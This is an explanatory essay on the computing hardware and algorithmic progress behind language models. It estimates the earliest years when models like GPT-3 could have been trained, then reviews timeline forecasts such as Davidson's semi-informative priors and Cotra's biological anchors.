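Breakdowns look more serious, and Epoch AI doesn't list a failure rate among its inputs. Meta recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days while training Llama 3 on 16,384 chips. At the same rate per chip, 16.8 million cards would have an interruption every 11 seconds. The run could succeed only if the other copies of the model kept running while technicians repaired the broken one, and nobody had built such a system at anything near this scale.

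Epoch AI concludes that 2012 technology was enough to train a model as big as GPT-4, but 10²⁶ operations is more than GPT-4 probably took. Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* estimates that GPT-4 took around 2 × 10²⁵. For a model of that size, 3.2 million 2012 gaming cards would have been enough, at a total cost of about $1 billion. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's chips for GPT-4 cost around $400 million, so ten years of progress in chips cut the cost by a factor of only about 2.4. Gaming cards already provided arithmetic very cheaply in 2012, whereas OpenAI paid data-centre prices.

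### ENIAC, Titan and rented H100s

MIT FutureTech priced the same 10²⁶ operations on ENIAC, on Titan and on rented H100s. It treated that number as typical for training current frontier models such as Anthropic's Claude Opus. The number falls within the range that Epoch AI's *models over 1e25 flop* gives for Claude Opus 4, released in 2025, which is 5 × 10²⁵ to 2 × 10²⁶. Training later models has probably taken more operations.

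The method is to work out how many operations a machine performs in its lifetime and what it costs to buy and power, then to multiply:

| | ENIAC, 1946 | Titan, 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| Working speed | 500 FLOP/s | 6.75 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s (25% of peak) |
| Lifetime | 9 years | 7 years |
| Operations in a lifetime | 1.4 × 10¹¹ | 1.5 × 10²⁴ |
| Purchase price | $487,000 | $97 million |
| Electricity over the lifetime | $237,000 | $30 million |
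| Machines needed for 10²⁶ operations | 700 trillion | 67 |
| Total in 2026 dollars | $9 × 10²¹ | $12 billion |

In 2026, performing 10²⁶ operations on H100s costs $105 million at $1.50 per GPU-hour. An H100 running at 40% of its peak performs 1.4 × 10¹⁸ operations an hour, so the total is 70 million GPU-hours.

These sums reproduce the published totals, but MIT FutureTech miscalculates the ratio between them. It says the cost fell 719 trillion-fold between ENIAC and Titan. Dividing $9 × 10²¹ by $12 billion gives about 750 billion, or about 720 billion with the unrounded ENIAC cost, so the published ratio is a thousand times too large. Because of this error, MIT FutureTech concludes that hardware efficiency grew almost 2,000 times more than investment from 1946 to 2012. With the correct ratio, and MIT FutureTech's own figure of 1.5-fold a year for investment growth, efficiency grew less than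 twice as much as investment.

The broader conclusion about 1946 still holds by a wide margin. Seven hundred trillion ENIACs would cost 70 million times the world's present annual output and draw about 10²⁰ watts, roughly 600 times the power of all the sunlight reaching Earth.

The Titan figure makes training in 2012 look more affordable than it was. It includes only the cost of the share of each machine's life that the training uses, so $12 billion pays for 67 Titans running for seven years. To finish in three months, a laboratory would have had to buy about 1,900 Titans for about $180 billion, then find other work for them. The GTX 580s come to about $5 billion for the same job. Most of the gap comes from the hardware, since Titan's price included 64-bit arithmetic, host computers and a fast network, while Epoch AI's figure covers only the cards.

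### Text, power and chips

None of these calculations includes the training text. OpenAI collected GPT-2's 40 GB, about 8 million documents, by following links that Reddit users had upvoted. There was plenty of other text in 2005, although Reddit opened only in June of that year and a reader of Dynomight's post doubted that anyone could have built such a collection then. In 2006 Google released counts of word sequences from about a trillion words of web pages, roughly 150 times as much text as GPT-2's collection. Even without the web, a thousand typists working at 60 words a minute could have entered 40 GB of printed text in about a year.

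For the largest models, text could have been a tighter limit than hardware. Under the Chinchilla rule, a model trained with 10²⁶ operations needs about 18 trillion tokens, or nearly 14 trillion words. Google counted about 130 million distinct books in 2010. At 100,000 words each, they would total about 13 trillion words, and most existed only on paper. The public archive Common Crawl collected about 3.8 billion web pages in 2012, perhaps 4 trillion tokens before anyone removed duplicates and junk. A search company might have had enough text, but an outside laboratory would have had to train on the same text several times or accept a weaker model. By comparison, DeepSeek had more than 32 trillion tokens for its 2026 models.

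MIT FutureTech argues that the supply of text depends on hardware. The web grew because millions of people could afford computers, and scanned books are of little use without character recognition, which is a form of AI. A forecaster who considers only processing speed can therefore arrive at a date that is too early.

Power would have been a serious obstacle for the gaming cards. Nvidia rated the GTX 580 at 244 watts, so 16.8 million of them would draw 4.1 GW, not counting the computers around them. Epoch AI says companies have discussed data centres of 1 to 5 GW for 2030. Running the cards for three months would use about 9 TWh, which would cost around $540 million at the electricity price that MIT FutureTech assumes for Titan. Apertus used about 5 GWh for its 6.74 × 10²⁴ operations, so the old cards would need roughly 120 times as much energy per operation.

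Nvidia could not have supplied the cards quickly either. Its revenue in the financial year to January 2012 was about $4 billion, less than the price of this order. Part of a card's price goes to other companies, but the order would still have taken up most of Nvidia's output for a year or more. A GPT-4-sized run would have needed only a fifth as many cards, which seems possible within a year if other customers had waited.

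Unwillingness to spend these sums was a much bigger obstacle than the technology. AlexNet's two graphics cards cost about $1,000 and performed at most about 1.6 × 10¹⁸ operations in six days, so the run Epoch AI imagined was more than 60 million times as large. Public institutions can pay for large runs once they see a reason to, as the Swiss national supercomputing centre did for Apertus, which took about 6 million GPU hours. But in 2005 or 2012, nobody had evidence that a language model would be worth the expense.

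### The earliest years

The table gives the earliest year in which somebody with the recipe and the stated budget could have finished training each model. The gaming-card figures assume three months of training at 40% utilization. They also assume a total cost of twice the price of the cards, since Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* finds that GPUs make up about half of what developers spend on training. The cards for GPT-3 are priced at $499, their launch price, and the later ones at $300.

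| Model | FLOP | Hardware | Budget | Earliest year | Actual release | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 10²¹ | BlueGene/L | $290 million, including Purple | 2006 | 2019 | Computation may be four times higher |
| GPT-3 | 3.1 × 10²³ | 63,000 GTX 580s | $63 million | 2011 | 2020 | Network between the cards |
| GPT-4 | 2 × 10²⁵ | 4 million GTX 580s | $2.4 billion | about 2013 | 2023 | Breakdowns, text |
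| Claude Opus 4 | 10²⁶ | 20 million GTX 580s | $12 billion | about 2014 | 2025 | Text, power, chip production |

GPT-3 is the most striking case, because a large company could easily have afforded $63 million in 2011 and the web already held enough text. Its 63,000 cards are only about three times the number of graphics processors in the Titan supercomputer, which began operating a year later. The estimates in the last two rows are much less certain, since they depend on engineering that nobody had attempted.

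GPT-2 could have been trained earlier with a longer training run. Japan's Earth Simulator, the fastest computer of 2002, would have needed about 11 months at its benchmark speed, so it could have finished in 2003. Better methods would make an even earlier date possible. Karpathy reported in January 2026 that he could beat GPT-2's score on a set of 22 tests after 3.04 hours of training on eight H100s, which is at most 9 × 10¹⁹ operations. With that recipe, ASCI White, the fastest computer of 2001, could have trained a model matching GPT-2 on those tests in about five months.

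## Better algorithms and the hardware needed to discover them

At 40% utilization, Karpathy's 2026 recipe matches GPT-2 with a thirtieth to a hundredth of the computation that OpenAI used in 2019. Researchers call such savings algorithmic progress, although better training data accounts for part of them. These savings reduce the requirement C(t) over time. How fast it falls is much less certain than how fast hardware grows, and researchers may have needed fast computers to discover the methods behind the savings.

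### How fast the training requirement falls

One way to measure the fall is to choose a level of performance and track the least training computation anyone has needed to reach it. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) reports that the computation needed to match AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012, fell 44-fold by 2019, or about 1.7-fold a year.

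The alternative is to fit a statistical model to many systems at once, to try to separate the effect of more computation from the effect of a later date. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) did this with 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, and is the source of Epoch's threefold figure. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives the study's result as a halving of the computation required every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is a 2.7-fold fall per year, with an interval of 1.8-fold to 6.3-fold. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) still relies on a 2024 study for its figure of 2-fold to 6-fold.

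A newer estimate comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. Most tests of AI are useful for only a year or two before the best models get nearly everything right, so they combined 38 tests to put 179 models on a single scale of capability. Then they took three families of Meta's Llama models. Within a family, the models differ in size but share the same training method, which shows how much capability rises with computation alone. Call this slope k. At the frontier, capability rose faster than extra computation could explain, by an amount Δb each year. The yearly saving is then

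exp(Δb / k) = exp(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6.

Because k is in an exponent, small errors in it greatly change the estimated saving. The Llama 2 family alone gives a saving of 4-fold a year, and the Llama 3.1 family alone gives 20-fold. Across all three families, Ho and colleagues estimate a range of 1-fold to 50-fold.

The highest figures are for catch-up progress, meaning how quickly later models reach a capability that some earlier model already had. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), fits a separate line for each level of capability among models from 2023 to 2025. The median line falls 16-fold a year, and a subjectively weighted average falls about 60-fold. The author expects a 20-fold fall the following year.

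Lines like these are often drawn through only a few AI models. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives an extreme example. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and took about a fifth of the training computation. If that rate continued for a year, the computation needed would fall by a factor of 5¹², or 244 million. A weakness of the statistical models is that they assume every laboratory has equally good methods at any given time. Correcting for this could make the estimated growth up to nine times slower.

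| Estimate | Yearly fall in training computation | Range | Years for a thousandfold fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | about 3-fold | 1.8 to 6.3 | 6.3 |
| Ho and colleagues | 6-fold | 1 to 50 | 3.9 |
| Epoch AI, best guess including later stages of training | 10-fold | 2 to 50 | 3.0 |
| MIRI, median line | 16-fold | not given | 2.5 |
| MIRI, author's expectation | 20-fold | 2 to 200 | 2.3 |

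### Small models and the running requirement

Experiments at small scale give much lower rates. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Dwarkesh Podcast, 2026), researchers trained models with different combinations of public recipes and text collections from 2019 to 2025, using up to 10¹⁹ operations. Newer text reduced the computation needed 12-fold, and newer model designs reduced it 3.7-fold. Together they reduced it only about 15-fold over the six years, or 1.57-fold a year. Multiplying the separate gains would give 44-fold, so they seem to overlap, although the researchers describe them as mostly independent.

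Karpathy's recipe points to a similar rate. A 30-fold to 115-fold saving in operations over seven years is 1.6-fold to 2-fold a year, whereas 10-fold a year would have made the saving ten-million-fold. Byrnes, in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), suggests that the fall in cost, from $43,000 to $73 on Karpathy's figures, came from factors of 6 for cheaper hardware, 5 for better learning algorithms, 2.5 for fitting the program to the hardware and 8 for better data. These are guesses, but the factors for algorithms and data, the two that reduce the number of operations, multiply to 40, which is within the measured range.

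The hardware needed to run a model of a given ability has shrunk too. Epoch AI points out that OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b took about as much computation to train as GPT-3 and does much better on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. It has an eighth as many parameters and uses about a fiftieth as many for each token. GPT-3's parameters would fill the memory of 15 RTX 4090 gaming cards, while gpt-oss-20b fits on one card with 16 GB of memory. This level of ability therefore took at most about five years to reach a single gaming card. However, gpt-oss-20b usually writes out its reasoning before it answers, which offsets some of the speed gained from using fewer parameters per token.

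Prices show a similar trend. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* cites an estimate that the price of reaching a fixed score on graduate-level science questions with open models falls 3.2-fold a year, excluding the effect of cheaper hardware. Byrnes thinks most of this fall comes from distillation, in which a small model learns from the output of a larger one.

### Gains that appear only at large scale

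If new methods save more computation in large training runs than in small ones, no single yearly rate of improvement applies to both. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* by separating modern methods into their components. They tried to find the sources of the efficiency gain implied by the 2024 estimate, which was about 22,000-fold for language models over roughly ten years.

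They started with a small transformer and removed improvements one at a time, including better optimizers (the rules for adjusting parameters) and better ways of encoding word order. Most of the improvements each saved less than half the computation. The complete modern design was 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM, the type of network that most language models used before transformers, whereas multiplying the individual gains would have given 21.7. Adding other papers' estimates for improvements they had not tested brought the total to 76-fold, still about 290 times too small to account for the gain they were trying to explain.

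Next they trained both types of network at several sizes. To reach a modest level of performance, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as the transformer, but to reach a better one it needed 29 times as much. They extended these curves to 1.3 × 10²² operations, typical of notable models in 2023:

- switching from LSTMs to transformers: 352-fold
- choosing the right balance of parameters and text (the Chinchilla rule): 3.7-fold
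- everything else: 2.6-fold

The total gain from better algorithms is about 3,360-fold, or 2.1-fold a year. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of it comes from the switch to transformers and the Chinchilla rule, both of which save more computation as models grow. A project limited to 10¹⁶ operations gained perhaps 20-fold from the same decade of research. Hardware improved 32-fold over ten years under Moore's law, so small projects gained more from hardware than from algorithms.

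The weak point of the 352-fold figure is that it extrapolates across five orders of magnitude from LSTM experiments that used less than 10¹⁷ operations. *Algorithmic progress in language models* had also looked for changes in how performance responds to scale and found almost none. But it relied on data from published models, where newer methods come with larger budgets, so their effects are hard to separate. Even small direct experiments are better suited to this question.

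Scale dependence also means that the measured rate of algorithmic progress can be high when nobody is inventing anything. A mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token, needs about half as much computation as an ordinary transformer at any size. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that if a laboratory trains larger and larger models of this kind without changing the design, their efficiency grows about 63% a year relative to an LSTM but stays constant relative to an ordinary transformer.

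In earlier estimates, software supplied nearly half of the combined growth from computation and better methods. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) suggests a smaller share. It estimates that computation at the frontier grew almost 5,000-fold while methods shared across the industry improved efficiency 7.5-fold, so shared methods account for about a fifth of the combined growth on a logarithmic scale. That share excludes methods particular to one developer, and the computation needed for the same capability can differ between developers by a factor of up to 61.

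### Why the rates can't be run backwards

The rate at which algorithms improve after a capability appears is a poor guide to how much computation much older methods would have needed to produce it. GPT-2 needed 10²¹ operations in 2019, and multiplying by three for each earlier year gives 2 × 10³⁵ operations for the methods of 1989. But those methods might not have produced GPT-2's abilities with any amount of computation. Hernandez and Brown argue that the work that first makes a capability possible can improve efficiency by an astronomically larger factor than the gains measured afterwards. They suspect that efficiency often improves faster before a capability appears than after.

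Modern methods would have helped a small old machine much less than they help a large new one. For a project with 10¹⁶ operations, using the 22,000-fold figure instead of 20-fold overstates the gain about a thousandfold. If hardware doubles every 18 months, that error makes the calculated date 15 years too early.

Catch-up rates are even less suitable for estimating when a first system could have been built. DistilBERT, a small language model that learned from a larger one called BERT, kept 97% of BERT's abilities with about 3% of the training computation. Nobody could have used this shortcut before BERT existed. Likewise, any saving that depends on text from a stronger model is available only after someone has trained that model without it.

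However, small-scale measurements may understate what small machines could do. A contributor to *Revisiting algorithmic progress* notes that techniques for training large models often do worse than older ones when compute is limited, and that few people work on getting more out of small amounts of compute. Rewriting the software for the PDP-11, for instance, made training a tiny transformer about 70 times faster. Nobody knows how much a field of researchers limited to such machines would have discovered.

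### A digit recognizer from 1989

An old neural network provides a cleaner test of what later ideas could have done on older hardware. In 1989 Yann LeCun and colleagues trained a network of about 1,000 neurons to read handwritten digits from postcodes, using 7,291 images of 16 × 16 pixels. Training took three days on a Sun-4 workstation. In *Deep Neural Nets* (2022), Karpathy rebuilt the network and trained it on a laptop in about 90 seconds, roughly 3,000 times as fast. His copy misread about 4.1% of the test digits.

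He then changed the training method while keeping the original images and the size of the network. The main changes were:

- Adam, an optimizer that sets a separate step size for each parameter
- data augmentation, which shifted the training images slightly so that the network saw more variety
- dropout, which switches off random neurons during training so that the network doesn't rely too heavily on any of them

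Together with a few smaller changes, these reduced the error to about 1.6%, which Karpathy counts as a 60% improvement. The finished network was no slower, so a computer that could run the 1989 version could have run this one too. Training took more computation because it went through the images 80 times instead of 23. On the Sun-4, it would have taken about ten days.

The hardware of 1989 was therefore enough to train and run the better recognizer, but finding the recipe would have been much harder. At ten days per attempt, one workstation could test about 35 variations a year, while Karpathy's laptop could test one every five minutes.

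Training on seven times as many images reduced the error further, to about 1.25%, again without slowing the finished network. Karpathy expected any further reduction to require a larger network, which takes more computation both to train and to run. He concluded that if he had gone back to 1989 with everything he knew, he would eventually have needed a bigger computer.

### The case that ideas waited for machines

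Moravec applied this argument to the whole field, citing the three decades when AI programs ran at about 1 MIPS. The price of 1 MIPS fell from millions of dollars in the 1960s to $100,000 for a Vax in the early 1980s, $10,000 for a Sun-3 workstation, and $1,000 for a personal computer in 1990. Laboratories used the savings to buy computers for more researchers.

After 1990 the power available to each program doubled every year, reaching 500 MIPS by 1998, and Moravec linked a series of advances to this growth. At 10 MIPS, programs that read printed text relied on rules written by people to recognize parts of letters. At 100 MIPS, new programs could learn unusual typefaces from examples. In 1996 a program called EQP proved an algebra conjecture that mathematicians had failed to prove for sixty years. The proof took five weeks at 50 MIPS and would have taken nearly five years on a typical AI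 computer of the 1980s.

His best comparison is with chess. From 1960, computer companies lent chess programmers their largest machines for the publicity, and chess programs improved steadily while the rest of AI seemed stuck. But chess also attracted talented programmers and machine designers, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of hardware. Later software could have played at Kasparov's level on a 1994 PC, so if supercomputers were needed, it must have been to discover how to write that software.

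MIT FutureTech makes a similar case for language models. In 1948, Claude Shannon showed how to use statistics to predict the next piece of an English text. Frank Rosenblatt invented the perceptron, a simple artificial neuron, in 1957 and was discussing deeper networks by 1962. In 1990, Jeffrey Elman proposed predicting the next word with a neural network. MIT FutureTech quotes a review from the same year by Bernard Widrow and Michael Lehr, who complained that slow computers kept neural networks "relatively small". MIT FutureTech infers that faster computers would have led researchers to the missing ideas sooner by showing which existing ideas worked.

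In Dynomight's account, cheaper computation lets people try more demanding models, and promising results attract more researchers and money, which lead to further ideas and larger experiments. In 1961 engineers understood the physics of a moon landing well enough to justify its enormous cost, but in 2000 nobody knew what a good language model would cost or whether it would be useful. Dynomight imagines a civilization that collapses and recovers, remembering only that 10²¹ operations can train a useful model of text. Its people would probably build one once they had hardware like ours in 2005, when BlueGene/L could have trained one. On this view, our own researchers lacked a reason to try until cheap experiments produced promising results.

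### What published discoveries cost

In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) estimated the computation used to develop 36 methods that went into Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, two leading open models. For each method, he added up the computation used by the experiments in the paper that introduced it. After leaving out nine methods that needed almost no computation, he found that the total per method grew 2.5-fold a year (95% interval 1.9 to 3.4). If that continues, the typical new method will take 10²⁴ operations by 2028, about three times as many as training GPT-3 took.

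Even so, about half of the 36 methods took no more computation than training GPT-2, and about half needed no more hardware than eight H100s. The experiments in the paper that introduced the transformer took 4 × 10¹⁹ operations. Eight GTX 580 gaming cards, which together cost $4,000 in 2010, could have run them in about three months at 40% utilization, seven years before the paper appeared.

These totals leave out failed experiments, which authors rarely report, and the later work of checking that a method still helps in larger models. The omission is serious because many ideas that look good at small scale fail at large scale, according to Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5. But researchers with less hardware would have run smaller experiments and stopped the unpromising ones sooner. Barnett therefore warns that his figures are lower bounds on how much computing researchers used, but not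 on how much they needed.

Discovering an algorithm can also require fast hardware even when it takes little total computation. ZeRO, a way of dividing a model's training data and parameters among many processors, took almost no computation to develop, but its inventors needed processors with a combined speed of 5 × 10¹⁶ operations a second to test it. They could not have done the same work on one slow computer, even with more time.

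The Chinchilla rule shows that a simple idea can require large experiments to discover. Developers had been training models with too many parameters on too little text since 2020, and corrected this only in 2022. Byrnes gives two likely reasons for the delay: the mistake mattered little until models became very large, and finding it took a series of expensive training runs.

### Ideas that people neglected

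Hardware does little to explain why backpropagation, the backward calculation used to train neural networks, was slow to catch on. Several people discovered it before it came into general use in the mid-1980s, including Paul Werbos, who described it in his 1974 doctoral thesis. According to Moravec, AI programs had about 1 MIPS of computing power both in 1974 and in the mid-1980s. LeCun's Sun-4 ran at about 10 MIPS, so a 1974 computer would have taken about ten times as long to train his digit recognizer, or about a month. Such a long run would have been difficult but possible on a machine shared by a whole laboratory, and easier on a workstation that belonged to one person.

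Neural networks also became unpopular while computers were improving rapidly. In Edge AI and Vision Alliance's *The Oral History of AI*, LeCun recalls a "black period" when other researchers ignored and mocked them, and he stopped working on them from 1996 to 2002. If computer speed had been the only obstacle, interest should have grown.

LeCun also remembers that data was expensive, and AlexNet shows how much this could matter. Its training took at most 1.6 × 10¹⁸ operations, which ASCI Red, the fastest computer of 1997, could have performed in about 17 days at its benchmark speed. However, AlexNet learned from 1.2 million labelled photographs from ImageNet, a collection researchers assembled from the web and first presented in 2009. Like web text, such a collection could exist only once many people owned computers, and estimates of C for a single machine leave out this requirement.

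Even the shortage of hardware was partly due to funding and opinion. In 1976, a Cray-1 was already over a hundred times faster than the computers in AI laboratories. According to Moravec, AI researchers made do with ageing equipment because military support fell sharply after the Vietnam War, and some kept using slow machines from habit or because they thought 1 MIPS should be enough. LeCun (2019) also treats the two explanations as compatible, writing in *Deep Learning Hardware* that the available hardware and software tools had greatly influenced neural-network research.

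### Telling the explanations apart

The most direct way to test whether a discovery had to wait for better hardware is to repeat it with an earlier period's computing budget and see whether the new method visibly beats the old one. Epoch AI reads Gundlach's results as showing that a transformer is about six times as efficient as an LSTM at 10¹⁵ operations. In 1997, when the LSTM was published, one Pentium II could have performed that many operations in about a year, and thirty could have done so in under two weeks. An ordinary university department could therefore have seen the transformer's advantage if anyone had thought of the design. The same test would probably favour the hardware explanation for the Chinchilla rule, since the old and new ways of balancing parameters and training text perform almost equally well in small models.

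Laboratory records could settle some of the older cases. If the people who discovered backpropagation early tried it on real problems and gave up because the programs ran too slowly, then hardware held them back. If they never tried, or couldn't get anyone to fund the attempt, a faster computer might not have helped.

For current research, a funder could give extra computation to randomly chosen groups and compare their discoveries with those of similar groups that received an equal amount of money for salaries. The groups would have to report their failures too, because published successes alone can't show how many attempts a discovery takes.

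## Turning a hardware requirement into a probability forecast

If researchers in 1970 failed to build AI because their machines were too slow, their failure is weak evidence about what researchers can do in 2026. A hardware requirement therefore rules out early dates and also changes how much weight a forecast should give to past failures.

### Ruling out early dates

Suppose a forecaster gives AI a 2% chance of arriving in each of the next 50 years, and then learns that no computer will be able to run it for ten years. The 20% that covered those ten years has to go somewhere, and where it goes depends on what the forecast was about:

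- If it was a forecast of when the software would be ready, some software may now be finished early and have to wait. The 20% moves to the moment when the hardware arrives, and later years stay at 2%.
- If the forecaster had no view about software and simply spread the probability evenly, the 20% is shared among the remaining 40 years, which rise to 2.5% each.
- If programmers can't make progress without the hardware, because they need it for experiments, the whole forecast moves back ten years.

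When the hardware date is itself uncertain, the forecast becomes a product:

P(AI by year t) = P(enough hardware by t) × P(software by t, given enough hardware by t)

If there is a 60% chance of enough hardware by 2036, and a 30% chance of the software in that case, the chance of AI by 2036 is 18%. Once hardware has certainly passed the requirement, the hardware probability is 1, and the requirement adds no further delay. More hardware may still help people find the software, but that is a separate argument.

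Setting the first factor to zero is justified only for dates before hardware reaches a true lower bound, and nearly all the published figures are estimates of how much computing power would probably be enough. A forecaster who treats Bostrom's 10¹⁷ operations a second as a lower bound would conclude that human-level AI has no chance of running on a $1,600 gaming card before about 2048. The figure justifies only a lower probability for earlier dates, and how much lower is a matter of judgement.

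### How past failures count

The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how likely the sun is to rise tomorrow if all we know is that it has risen every day so far. Laplace's rule for such questions assumes that each trial has the same unknown chance of success, and that every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely before the first trial. After n failures and no successes, the chance of success on the next trial is 1/(n + 2).

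People usually date AI research from a 1956 conference at Dartmouth College, so by 2026 it had gone 70 years without producing human-level AI. Laplace's rule of succession then gives a 1/72, or 1.4%, chance of human-level AI in the next year. If only the last 10 years had adequate hardware, the other 60 were not real attempts, and the rule gives 1/12, or 8.3%.

A forecaster who can't decide between these might start by giving each a weight of 50%. But the failures themselves are evidence about which is right. Under Laplace's rule, the chance of n failures in a row is 1/(n + 1), so the calculation goes:

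1. If all 70 years counted, the chance of seeing no success was 1/71.
2. If only 10 years counted, it was 1/11.
3. The weight on the late start rises to (1/11) ÷ (1/11 + 1/71), or about 87%.
4. The chance for next year is 0.87 × 8.3% + 0.13 × 1.4%, or about 7.4%.

The long record of failure therefore pushes the forecast towards the view on which most of that record doesn't matter.

This rule is a toy model that assumes hardware became adequate all at once and that the yearly chance of success has been constant since. Most seriously, it ignores visible partial progress, so a year in which programs learned to write software counts as a failure just as 1957 does. It also starts from a 50% chance of success in the first year, which is implausibly high for such an ambitious project.

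That last assumption produces most of the effect. If the chance in the first year was 1/300 instead, next year's chance is 0.27% when all 70 years count and 0.32% when only 10 do. The failures raise the weight on the late start only from 50% to 54%.

### Davidson's semi-informative priors

Davidson (2021) developed this kind of calculation into a full forecast in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*. He imagines someone who goes into isolation in 1956 and hears only how much research and computing power has gone into AI each year, and that nobody has succeeded yet. Success means building programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost.

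As of the end of 2020, Laplace's rule gives a 20% chance of success by 2036. Counting only the years since 2000, roughly when computing power comparable to the brain's became affordable, raises the chance to 43%. Davidson rejects both numbers, because the same rule implies a 91% chance that the first ten years of research would have succeeded.

He replaces Laplace's 50% with a first-year chance between 1/1000 and 1/100, and takes 1/300 as his central value. He based this range on how long comparable projects took, including 11 major scientific and technical advances with a median of 75 years. He considers all these comparisons fairly weak. The table gives his estimates of the chance of success by 2036.

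| Chance in the first year | Counting from 1956 | Counting from 2000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 20% | 43% |
| 1/50 | 12% | 19% |
| 1/100 | 8.9% | 12% |
| 1/300 | 4.2% | 4.8% |
| 1/1000 | 1.5% | 1.5% |

The start date matters only for forecasters who were optimistic at the outset. Someone who expected AI to take centuries learned little from 44 years of failure on slow machines, so ignoring those years barely raises their estimate. For the same reason, Davidson argues that the failures so far can't justify a very low probability. A forecaster who gives AI a 1% chance by 2036 must have thought from the beginning that it was extremely hard.

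A forecast can give some years partial weight. Davidson does this in response to the objection that people have been trying to automate their work since 5000 BC. With a first-year chance of 1/100, counting every year since then in full gives a probability of only 0.22% by 2036. Weighting each year by the pace of technological progress reduces the thousands of years before 1956 to the equivalent of 139 and raises the probability to 5.0%. A forecaster could treat slow hardware the same way, giving the years before 2000 a small weight instead of none.

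Davidson's other way to include hardware is to define a trial as a 1% increase in the largest amount of computation used to develop an AI system, instead of as a calendar year. On his figures, that amount grew by about 17.7 orders of magnitude (factors of ten) between 1956 and GPT-3 in 2020. By 2036 it would grow by another 3.3 if the largest project spent $100 million, or 6.3 if it spent $100 billion. The 16 years to 2036 would then contain about a fifth to a third as many trials as the previous 64. His central probability estimate for 2036 is 15% with trials based on computation, up from 4% with calendar years.

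One version has an explicit hardware floor. It assumes that the first such system will use at least as much computing power as the brain, and that developers must run it for at least two weeks to find its faults. At 10¹⁵ operations a second, that takes about 10²¹ operations, and below that amount the probability is zero. The same version gives a 50% chance of success by 10⁴¹ operations, an estimate of all the computation that animals' nervous systems performed during evolution. That is 20 orders of magnitude above the floor, and GPT-3 had already covered 2.5 of them. If computation grows by another g orders of magnitude, the chance of success is

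g ÷ (20 + 2.5 + g),

or 13% for the smaller budget and 22% for the larger.

The floor is the weak part, because 10¹⁵ operations a second is an estimate of what would be enough, and a better program might need less. If so, trials below the floor should have counted. Davidson says he doesn't literally believe any of these biological assumptions, but he gives them the same weight as his other estimate based on computation, and including them raises his central estimate from about 10% to the 15% given above.

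Davidson's overall estimate in 2021 was 8% by 2036, with a range of 1% to 18%. He expected the $100 million budget to buy about 7 × 10²⁶ operations in 2036. Training Claude Opus 4 took roughly 10²⁶ in 2025, and at fivefold growth a year the largest training runs would pass his figure in about 15 months, some ten years early. That is a reason to raise his estimate, but five more years have also passed without success, which he calculated would lower the 8% to 4.6%.

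The calculation leaves out how capable AI has become, which Davidson says some people will consider the most important evidence. Suppose someone thinks that systems as good as today's were five times as likely to exist by now if human-level AI is coming by 2036 as they were if it isn't. Their probability of human-level AI by 2036 would then rise from 4.6% to 19%, or to 49% if the factor were 20. This factor matters more than anything in the table, and nobody has a good way to measure it.

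### Cotra's biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report for Open Philanthropy makes the fullest use of the hardware argument. It forecasts transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Her method, which Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* also outlines, has five steps:

1. Estimate the computing speed needed to run a system comparable to the brain. Cotra started from Carlsmith's 10¹⁵ operations a second and allowed about ten times more.
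2. Estimate how much computation it would take to train such a system with the methods of 2020.
3. Reduce that amount each year as methods improve.
4. Estimate how much computation the largest project can afford each year, from the price of computation and the willingness to spend.
5. For each year, find the probability that the affordable amount exceeds the requirement.

The training requirement in step 2 is by far the hardest to estimate. Cotra estimated it using six comparisons with biology, which she called anchors, and gave each a weight. Epoch AI describes what each anchor assumes. The sizes of the neural-network anchors in the table are approximate.

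| Anchor | What training is assumed to take | Weight | Operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | The computation a brain performs from birth to age 32 | 5% | 10²⁴ before adjustment |
| Neural network, short horizon | A brain-sized network that learns from tasks lasting seconds or minutes | 15% | about 10³² |
| Neural network, medium horizon | The same, with tasks lasting hours or days | 30% | about 10³⁵ |
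| Neural network, long horizon | The same, with tasks lasting months or years | 20% | about 10³⁸ |
| Genome | A network with one parameter for each byte of the human genome (about 750 million), trained in a process like evolution | 10% | between the short and long horizons |
| Evolution | The computation of all nervous systems since the first neurons | 10% | 10⁴¹ |

The remaining 10% covers the possibility that all six are far too low.

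The horizon is the amount of experience a system needs to measure whether a change has made it better or worse. A program that predicts the next word gets this feedback at once, while one that learns to run a company might have to compute for months before getting it. A day has 86,400 seconds, so learning from a given number of day-long tasks takes 86,400 times as much computation as learning from the same number of one-second tasks.

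The lifetime anchor requires the least compute. GPT-4's training used about 20 times the anchor's unadjusted amount, yet GPT-4 was not transformative, so a network trained with 2023 methods needed more experience than a child does. Cotra had expected something like this and judged 2020 methods to be about 300 times less efficient than the brain.

At the other extreme, Colossus 2 would need about two trillion years at peak speed to perform 10⁴¹ operations. Almost all of that computation took place in nematodes, a group of tiny worms. (Astral Codex Ten gives the evolution anchor as 10⁴⁵, but Davidson, who worked from Cotra's draft, gives 10⁴¹, as does the discussion of *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*.)

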